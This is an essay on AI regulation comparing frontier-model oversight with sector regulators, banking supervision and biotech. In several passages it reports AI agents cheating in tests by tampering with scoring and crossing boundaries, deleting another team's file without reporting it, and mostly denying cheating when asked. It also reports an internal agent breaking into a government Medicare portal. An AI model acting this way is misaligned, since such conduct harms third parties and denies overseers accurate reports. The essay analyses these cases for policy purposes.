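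Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

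| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, cheated almost eight times as often as the company's Gemini 4 Neon. Businesses often choose cheaper models for routine work, so this is a reason to examine models below the frontier. But price does not explain all the results in the table. GPT-6.2 Sol costs less than Astra and did nearly as well, while Grok 4.7 did very badly although xAI is a leading developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A model's developer and release date seem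 to matter at least as much as whether it is at the frontier.

The differences near the top may be partly due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between about 4% and more than 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

The test's cheating rate does not measure how much damage an agent does, and a very capable agent that rarely cheats could do more harm than a weak one that often does. The results include only four open-weight models, so they give little idea of how the thousands of altered versions of such models behave. They also do not predict how a later release will score. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

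Good behaviour on one test does not carry over to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in documents or web pages, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. In Gray Swan's November competition for people who try to break safeguards, Nemotron failed on 11.4% of attempts and the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would break Nemotron's safeguards about 91% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra's about 6% of the time. A persistent attacker therefore gains much more from choosing a weakly protected model than the difference in failure rate per attempt suggests.

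Low scores for the leaders do not show that they are safe. Earlier in 2026, AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all of them cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It used another model to look for cases, and because that model may have missed some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. Its tasks and definitions differ from Gray Swan's, so the rates are not comparable.

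### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence against alarm about older models comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

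The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

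AI helped with some parts of the work. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the successful AI users did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

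So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With success rates as low as these, a trial would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

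The models in the trial were at the frontier in mid-2025 and are now well behind it, so the result suggests that sub-frontier models of that generation would not let many beginners make a virus within two months. It is less relevant to the best models people can now download, because GLM-5.2, which GLM-5.3 has since replaced, was already comparable to a closed model from December 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since newer tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences and users are getting better at asking for help.

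We also learn little from the trial about people with training. A biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and may need help with only one difficult step. The trial didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder for anyone. A useful next trial would give today's open-weight models to beginners and people with some experience, for longer than eight weeks.

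### Whether the delay helps defenders

The early-warning argument for a frontier-only body depends on the delay between a dangerous ability first appearing in a frontier model and criminals being able to download a model that has it. That delay is now months. Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers can use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

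This works best in cybersecurity, where a defender can repair a flaw permanently, though people still have to install the repair. A report on Epoch AI's page describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had repaired the flaws in good time, but an attacker could use the published fixes to locate them. A few months' warning helps little against an attack made in the days between the publication of a fix and its installation.

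Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's point seems right for organisations like Hugging Face, whose engineers can put a new model to work during an attack, and Papadatos's seems right for most hospitals, which don't have such engineers.

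A better model may be much less of an advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Governments can still use the time before open-weight developers catch up to make dangerous materials harder to buy or to stockpile treatments, but building a vaccine factory takes longer than that. Pilz and colleagues want governments to act early on abilities that strongly favour attackers and be ready to restrict their spread.

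To use the delay well, officials also need to know when it is about to end, and they cannot learn this from frontier models alone. AISI and CAISI already test open-weight models that trail the leaders, and can tell defenders how much time they have left. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones. A body with that remit would learn of a new danger early but might not notice when anyone could download a model that poses it.

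## Whether existing regulators can handle the rest

Limiting a body to frontier models is safe only if competent regulators cover the other models and most uses of AI. A competent regulator has legal power over whoever can fix a problem, enough staff and money to use that power, information about the underlying model, and the willingness to act. If it lacks any of these, a harm may go unaddressed. A well-funded agency with no authority over a developer can do little more than request changes, and an agency that has authority but no engineers may not know which changes to require.

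### Whom regulators can reach

Most regulators get their powers from laws about an activity, such as lending money, selling medical devices or employing people. Those laws bind a deployer whatever tools it uses, but they usually don't bind the company that trained the model, because it doesn't carry out the activity itself. The regulator can make the deployer stop using a faulty model or add checks around it, but often only the developer can repair the model.

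The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the strongest powers of any existing regulator, because it can keep many medical devices off the market until the maker produces evidence about them. By late 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. American law treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The firm in the hospital example would therefore probably have to satisfy the FDA before selling its tool for ranking patients. The company that trained the model would not, because it published the model for general use.

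The same rule does not cover an ordinary chatbot that people ask about chest pain, as long as its developer does not market it for that purpose. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had authorised none, although many people were already confiding in general-purpose chatbots.

Congress narrowed the FDA's reach further in 2016 by exempting some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can check the reasons for its advice themselves. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance on this exemption and said it would not enforce the device rules against certain programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. This leniency is reasonable for a program that applies a published formula but riskier for a language model, which can give a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

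The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves nothing in advance, but it can pursue unfair or deceptive conduct in most industries, by developers as well as deployers. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had run the system in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020, so the remedy came too late for the people its staff had followed or searched. Banks and most nonprofit organisations are outside the commission's authority, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court.

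Only some regulators can trace a problem back to a supplier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied documents and interviewed regulators, lenders and technology companies for a May 2025 review of AI in financial services. It found that the main banking regulators had authority to examine the technology companies that banks rely on, but the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions (member-owned lenders), had no such authority. If a credit union and a bank bought the same lending software, only the bank's regulator could inspect the seller. GAO had been asking Congress since 2015 to grant the credit union regulator that authority.

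Other uses of AI have no dedicated regulator. *Regulating AI in the UK* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) lists recruitment and employment, much of education and policing, benefits administration and tax fraud detection by central government, and unregulated parts of the private sector such as retail. General laws still apply. A shop that uses software to choose staff must obey equality and data protection law, but it needs no licence and can expect no routine inspection, so a rejected applicant usually has to suspect a problem and complain. The institute mainly examined regulators' legal powers and did not count cases, so its analysis is good evidence that the gaps exist but cannot show how many people they harm.

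A frontier body would fill few of these gaps, because most come from how a company uses AI rather than from the model's abilities. A recruitment regulator, or a general right to an explanation and an appeal, would do more for the rejected applicant.

### Staff and money

British ministers asked the main regulators in February 2024 to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The plans show what each regulator meant to do, but because the regulators wrote them, they are weak evidence of whether anyone had the staff to do it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to investigate a biased hiring tool, had a budget of £17.1 million a year for all its work, unchanged in cash terms since 2016.

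The government's £10 million for regulators' AI skills would have done little to change this. Split equally among a dozen regulators, it would give each about £830,000. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for eight people for one year. The Commons science and technology committee judged the sum clearly inadequate in May 2024. More recently, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, mostly concerning missing legal powers, and added that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it assembles the right skills.

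Regulators can also lose capacity. In March 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time staff. It said the cuts would spare inspectors and reviewers of drugs, devices and food. That protects the processing of applications, but the agency also needs people to write guidance on new kinds of software and notice when a type of product is causing problems.

Audits seldom measure whether agencies can oversee other people's AI. GAO's July 2025 review of generative AI in selected federal agencies found that their difficulties included getting enough technical resources and funding, but it examined their own use of the technology. An agency might run an excellent internal chatbot and still be unable to judge a manufacturer's evidence.

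Section 122 of the June 2026 House draft would have ordered a broader study, directing the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to identify risks and obstacles relating to AI and federal agencies. The study is sensible, but its timing is odd. The draft also gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Congress would almost certainly have settled how to oversee frontier AI before it learned whether existing regulators could handle the rest. A better law would at least set a deadline for the study and require Congress or the agencies to respond to it.

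### What regulators can learn about a model

An inspector who wants to know why a lender's software rejects certain applicants may need the AI developer's records, which the lender may not have. The lender has a contract with a software firm, which has another contract with the developer, and both contracts may protect trade secrets.

The FDA's rules for software updates illustrate the difficulty. In December 2024 the agency published final guidance on plans that manufacturers can submit with an application for a new AI device. A plan describes future changes to the device, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

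This works well for a company that trains its own model to find tumours in scans. A company that rents a general-purpose model through the developer's interface has less control, because the developer may alter or retire the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The company can ask for a contract that fixes the version, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. An open-weight model may therefore be easier for a product regulator to supervise, even if it worries a frontier body, because it stays the same until someone deliberately changes it.

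The FTC has statutory power to demand reports directly from AI developers without first alleging a violation. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Few sector regulators have a comparable power over companies outside their industry. The usefulness of the written answers still depends on how well FTC staff can assess them, and staff cannot easily repeat the companies' tests.

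### Whether they will act

Legal powers also have no effect unless an agency uses them. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could turn a few words into a detailed product review. The commission alleged that customers could flood the market with fake reviews, and its order barred the company from selling a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners objected that the tool also had honest uses. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman. In December 2025 the commission cancelled the order, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and the order burdened AI innovation.

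Either decision is defensible, but the statute and the alleged conduct were the same both times, so a company cannot tell from the FTC's powers alone what the agency will tolerate. British regulators face political pressure too. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former Amazon executive.

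A frontier body would have the same weakness. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, a member of the president's cabinet decides whether to suspend a model. Giving several regulators overlapping powers partly protects against this, because one may act when another will not, but it also exposes companies to more inquiries and less certainty.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In 2026, existing bodies in Australia had to deal with an AI developer that none of them supervised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare,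 the country's universal health insurance scheme.

The portal belongs to Services Australia, which administers welfare and health payments. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or other personal information.

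The central government bodies responsible for cyber security and AI learned of the breach three months after it happened. Most of that delay came before Services Australia received anything.

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI found and recorded the breach by the end of this period, in a review of billions of runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had a record of the breach but had not told Australia |
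| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had an email from OpenAI, but the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the cyber security coordinator did not know |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia's security team opened it about a day and a half later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The staff seem to have treated the email as an ordinary report of a software fault. They repaired the portal but did not recognize that the rest of the government should be told an AI agent had acted on its own.

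No agency clearly had jurisdiction over OpenAI. Services Australia could fix its own server but had no authority over the company. Cyber security agencies could help with the response, and the AI Safety Institute could test models and give advice. Privacy law probably offered little recourse, since the agent had apparently seen no personal information. It was also unclear whether criminal law applied, because hacking offences normally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

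The government commissioned a review from its own agencies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures work for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Services Australia helped conduct the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the review's conclusions about that agency deserve some caution.

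In an earlier, more independent audit, the national auditor (ANAO) examined in 2024 how Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the money-laundering regulator, managed cyber security incidents. *Management of cyber security incidents* found that neither was well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant incident. Services Australia accepted ten recommendations and AUSTRAC nine. The audit did not concern AI, but a regulator that would struggle to recover from a familiar kind of attack is unlikely to be ready for new kinds.

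### What the Australian regulator would cover

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about safety frameworks. The AI Safety Institute, inside the industry department, would assess the models, while the regulator could impose heavy penalties, so testing would be separate from enforcement.

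The plan had support from parliament and, in part, from OpenAI. In October, a parliamentary committee had recommended that independent experts work inside leading AI companies, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reports (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a safety regulator among them. The new Office of AI, which coordinates the work of other agencies (PM&C's *Office of AI*), will draft the legislation. The legislation is expected to reach parliament in early 2027 (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

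Existing regulators would mostly keep responsibility for other uses of AI. The Attorney-General's Department lists priorities that the government has divided among existing ministers. The communications minister is to legislate a duty of care for digital services, the attorney-general is consulting on privacy reform, and the employment minister handles safety at work. The government is also examining changes to consumer law. Someone misled by a small company's chatbot would therefore depend on these laws and their enforcers rather than on the new regulator.

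The proposal fits the Medicare case well if the developer is a company like OpenAI, because the security duties would cover internal development. But the agent got in through a public interface that required no password, and finding a flaw like that may not take a frontier model. If a smaller company's agent had done the same thing, the new regulator might have had no authority, depending on how the legislation defines a frontier company.

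One of the review's 18 recommendations, all of which the government has accepted, asks agencies to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which causes harm, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence, as Information Age describes it, has no frontier threshold, so police and prosecutors would be responsible for small developers as well as large ones. They would need technical help to decide which steps were reasonable. Prosecution would also be a slow substitute for a regulator that could inspect the company's controls before any harm occurred.

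### Strengthening regulators or adding a new one

Supporters of the sector approach can reply that governments should strengthen weak regulators, since a new frontier body would leave them as weak as before. They are right about many of these failures. With more money, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could employ people who can test hiring software. A short statute could let the credit union regulator examine suppliers, which would benefit every lender that used them, whatever the size of the model.

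In the Australian case, perfect handling by Services Australia would have saved at most nine of the 92 days. A duty to report within 72 hours of recording the breach would have brought the news at least 26 days earlier. The first 54 days would have been shorter only if OpenAI had monitored its agents more closely, which a welfare agency cannot ensure. Some regulator needs authority over developers, though it could be an existing one with new powers. Whichever regulator gets that authority, the duty to report need not be limited to frontier companies.

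A frontier body could help the other regulators, but it could also take their best people. The June House draft proposed a center that would have produced resources for other agencies to evaluate AI systems and met them twice a year to share methods. In *Keep Australians safe*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources likewise promises that the AI Safety Institute will give existing regulators independent advice on whether AI companies comply with the law. Such help takes little extra work, because a medicines regulator and a consumer regulator can use the same test for misleading medical answers.

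Specialists are harder to share. A data protection authority may have only one engineer who understands language models, and a new body with an interesting mission and higher pay will attract that person. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Britain's experience suggests that it was initially less of a problem than one might fear, because the taskforce found almost no frontier specialists in its own department and had to recruit mainly from outside. It could matter more now that regulators have begun to train their own specialists.

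The Australian review recommends that government staff spend time at frontier AI companies and that company staff spend time in government, which would bring in knowledge but also strengthen the government's ties to the firms it plans to regulate. Placements between the AI Safety Institute and the privacy or consumer regulator would do more to improve oversight of the models and uses outside the new regulator's remit. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the November announcement, "Where are those people in the plan?" A government can partly address this by funding specialists at the existing regulators in the same year it creates the frontier body, before the regulators and the new body have to compete for them.

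## What divided oversight has done in banking and biotechnology

The first public bodies for frontier AI date from 2023, so nobody yet knows how a split between such a body and existing regulators works over a decade or more. Banking and biotechnology have longer records of divided oversight. In the euro area, a central body supervises the largest banks and national authorities supervise the rest. The US Federal Reserve also divides banks by size, and its treatment of Silicon Valley Bank shows what can go wrong when a firm grows from one group into another. In US biotechnology, three existing agencies have shared oversight since 1986, without a specialised regulator.

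### Large and small banks in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) began directly supervising the euro area's "significant" banks in November 2014. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) counts 112 significant banks and 2,139 less significant ones. The ECB therefore directly supervises about 5% of the banks, but they hold more than four-fifths of the sector's assets.

A bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion. Under the legal criteria, which Lexploria reproduces, a bank also counts if its assets exceed 20% of its country's economic output, unless they are below €5 billion. It can also qualify if it is one of the three most significant banks in its country or asks for direct aid from the euro area's rescue fund. A bank that would be unremarkable in Germany can therefore be significant in Latvia. A compute threshold doesn't account for a model's importance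 within a country, so a mid-sized model would fall below it even if every hospital in a small country relied on that model.

National staff work alongside ECB staff in the teams that supervise the significant banks, so the ECB can use national experts without recruiting them all. The ECB also sets and monitors supervisory standards for the smaller banks. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice described the ECB's authority as exclusive, even over small banks, with national authorities helping to carry it out. The court was ruling against L-Bank, a German state development bank with more than €30 billion in assets, which had argued that its low risk justified national supervision. Anzini (2019), in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism?*, finds the court's view unconvincing because it leaves national supervisors no legal authority of their own.

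The ruling means that the ECB is responsible for the whole system of bank supervision. The €30 billion threshold determines who supervises a bank day to day, but the ECB remains responsible even when a small bank is badly supervised. Most proposals for frontier AI bodies, including the FINRA-style one from Hassabis, do not give any single institution this overall responsibility.

### How often the ECB takes over a smaller bank

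The ECB can take direct charge of a less significant bank, at the national authority's request or on its own initiative after consulting that authority. This power resembles the call-in powers that some people want for AI models. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, the then chair of the ECB's supervisory board called the power exceptional and said that officials should explore every alternative first (Nouy, 2018). The ECB had used it once by then, for three banks with the same owner.

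By the first quarter of 2020, the ECB had taken over supervision of 11 of more than 2,500 banks, according to a letter from Nouy's successor, Enria (2020). Ten of these cases were mostly administrative. Of those ten banks, five were moving business to the euro area because of Brexit and would soon be significant anyway. Three had shrunk below the criteria for significance but expected to meet them again, and two were Baltic subsidiaries about to join a single group.

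Only the eleventh resembles the case that worries people in AI, a small institution that turns out to be dangerous. Latvia's regulator asked the ECB to take over supervision of a troubled bank, and the ECB did so on 4 April 2019. On 15 August, 133 days later, the ECB judged that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and it withdrew the bank's licence the following February. One case isn't enough to show whether the ECB quickly saw a problem that the national regulator had been slow to act on, or whether the regulator asked for help only when the bank was past saving.

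The ECB's power to take over supervision of a bank may be useful even when unused, because national authorities may take the ECB's advice more seriously if it could replace them. But the ECB rarely uses the power, even though it is well staffed and gets detailed reports on every bank. This suggests that a call-in power is a poor substitute for regular supervision of firms below the threshold for central oversight.

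The EU divides bank supervision by subject as well as by size. Nouy explained that money laundering is outside the ECB's remit and stays with national authorities, however large the bank. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank under direct ECB supervision, of large-scale money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB supervised the bank's finances but had no authority over the misconduct that led to its failure. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority, which will directly supervise a small group of financial firms from 2028, chosen largely by risk. An AI law that gave a frontier body authority over only catastrophic risks could create a similar problem, because a company's carelessness about ordinary harms may be the earliest sign that it is careless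 about severe ones.

Studies of the two groups of banks suggest that central supervision is stricter but has side effects among the smaller banks left under local supervisors. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, found that banks expecting to come under the ECB cut lending more than other banks did, which shrank their balance sheets and strengthened their capital. This may have been a temporary effect of preparing for the new supervisor. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, made a sharper comparison by looking at different banks' loans to the same companies. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against these loans than banks under local supervisors. But particularly risky lending moved to the smaller banks, and the risk models of banks under the ECB became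 less informative.

The movement of risky lending is the finding that matters most for AI. If a frontier body makes leading developers refuse more requests, some customers will go to developers it does not supervise. Banks need money to lend, which limits how much business smaller banks can take on. The developer of an open-weight model faces no such limit, because its users supply their own computers.

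### Silicon Valley Bank and the 2018 law

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for American banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply such standards to groups with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Fed used this discretion in 2019 to sort large banks into four categories, an approach known as tailoring.

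Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money, much of which it put into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. Some 94% of deposits were uninsured, so most customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the group announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The bank had reported about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022.

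The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also blamed supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and failed to make it fix the ones they found. Finally, it blamed tailoring and a less assertive style of supervision that was introduced at about the same time.

In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which by its own account delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. In the meantime about eight people supervised the bank, often drawn from pools of examiners used to smaller banks. Scheduled supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Rosengren and Comati, in *Failure of SVB Oversight*,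 add that examiners judged banks below the threshold by comparing them with other regional banks. That was a poor comparison for Silicon Valley Bank, because nearly all its customers came from one industry and knew one another.

A team of about 20 took over in 2021 and inherited satisfactory ratings from the smaller team, which made staff reluctant to downgrade the bank quickly. In November 2021 the new team found six basic problems with how the bank managed its cash, but staff questioned whether they could reasonably change a rating only a few months old. The rules also gave the bank a long time to adjust to each new standard. In practice, supervisors treated a threshold meant to set the minimum as a reason not to ask for more. According to the review, they had not wanted to seem to be applying large-bank standards to smaller banks early.

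By the time it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings about its safety, roughly triple the number at similar banks. Officials had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to require improvements, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

### Would the old rules have saved it?

The Fed also estimated how the bank would have fared if neither Congress nor the Fed had changed the rules. The table lists the main differences.

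| Subject | Rules in force in March 2023 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's stress test | First test due in 2024 | First test in 2020, then every year |
| Easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals | Only the bank's own test, which it repeatedly failed | A standard test, on which it would have scored 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, against a required 100% |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of its main capital ratio, which was 12.1% | Included, for a ratio of 10.4% |
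| Plan for winding up the parent group | None required | Required from July 2019 |

The standard cash test is especially relevant to AI thresholds. Under the earlier rules, it applied to groups with $250 billion in assets *or* $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank never reached $250 billion in assets, but it exceeded the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020, so the test would have applied to it. The 2019 rules would eventually have applied a weaker version, which the bank would have passed with about 102%. But the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid the earlier rules.

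These differences look small compared with the run. To pass the full cash test in February 2023, the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in easily sold assets, a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were expected to withdraw in two days. A capital ratio of 10.4% was still well above the required 7%. The stress test might not have helped either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the harshest scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, but the bank's problem was rising rates.

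The better argument for the old rules is that they would have revealed the problem earlier. The bank would have had to publish its cash ratio every quarter, and that ratio would have fallen below 100% by March 2022, a year before the run. Managers might then have sold bonds at a smaller loss or found steadier depositors. This is plausible but impossible to prove, and the Fed's review warns that causes are hard to separate when there is only one failure to study.

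Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 rules, rejected the review's conclusions within weeks and defended lighter rules for banks below $250 billion, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman defends regulatory ‘tailoring’*. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* put more weight on inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases. Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), a comparison by lawyers, treats tailoring as one of two "exonerating factors" the review offered for Fed staff's slowness.

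Bowman later became vice chair for supervision and commissioned a second review from the consulting firm Starling. In September 2026, she announced its initial findings that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but believed it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Bowman said that tailoring had not caused the delays, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). The Fed has not released the full report. In a letter, senators had already questioned Starling's independence because of its connections to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

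Even if Starling is right about the culture, that answers only part of the case against the threshold. The larger team was already in place by March 2022, so its later hesitation does little to explain the three years in which the bank grew without that team, and it does not account for the missing cash test. The Fed's record supports both criticisms, that the higher threshold let problems build up and that supervisors used their authority too slowly once they had it. A new AI regulator could also act too slowly, even if its threshold were set correctly.

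The Fed plans to move the thresholds again, letting banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Banks also want the thresholds to rise automatically with the economy, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). Indexing makes sense for banks because inflation can push a bank over a fixed threshold without making it riskier. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) argues that the Fed's board made the 2023 failure possible, which is a reason to examine the new thresholds more closely than the old ones.

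### Biotechnology without a new regulator

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Companies were beginning to alter the genes of microbes and plants, and officials decided that this did not call for a new law or a new agency. Under the framework, regulators were to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, not by whether it had been genetically engineered. Britain's 2023 policy on AI is based on similar reasoning.

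The Department of Agriculture became responsible for plants that might act as pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and certain microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for food and drugs. Some products fall under all three agencies. If a company engineers maize to produce its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture considers the risk to other plants, the EPA assesses the insecticide, and the FDA reviews the maize as food. The agencies already had scientists, legal powers and experience with similar products, so companies could start using the system at once.

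Divided oversight worked less well for products that Congress had not foreseen when it wrote the laws. The British company Oxitec engineered male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, a species that spreads dengue and Zika, so that their offspring would die before adulthood. Males do not bite, and releasing enough of them should shrink the local population. The FDA regulated the mosquitoes on the theory that the inserted DNA was an animal drug, because it was meant to change how the animal's body worked. The drug category fit poorly, since veterinary drugs are usually meant to benefit the animal.

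Meanwhile, the EPA was regulating as pesticides another company's male mosquitoes, which carried a bacterium that stopped their mates' eggs from hatching. The two products had the same purpose and, for people living nearby, worked in much the same way. They went to different agencies because only one company had used genetic engineering, which was the distinction the framework was supposed to avoid.

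In August 2016 the FDA concluded that a trial of Oxitec's mosquitoes in the Florida Keys would not significantly affect the environment. In October 2017 it issued guidance giving the EPA responsibility for mosquitoes meant to control mosquito populations. The FDA kept responsibility for those meant to prevent disease in people, so the maker's stated purpose can decide which agency reviews an insect. Oxitec applied to the EPA to test a newer strain, received a trial permit in May 2020 and began releases in Florida in spring 2021.

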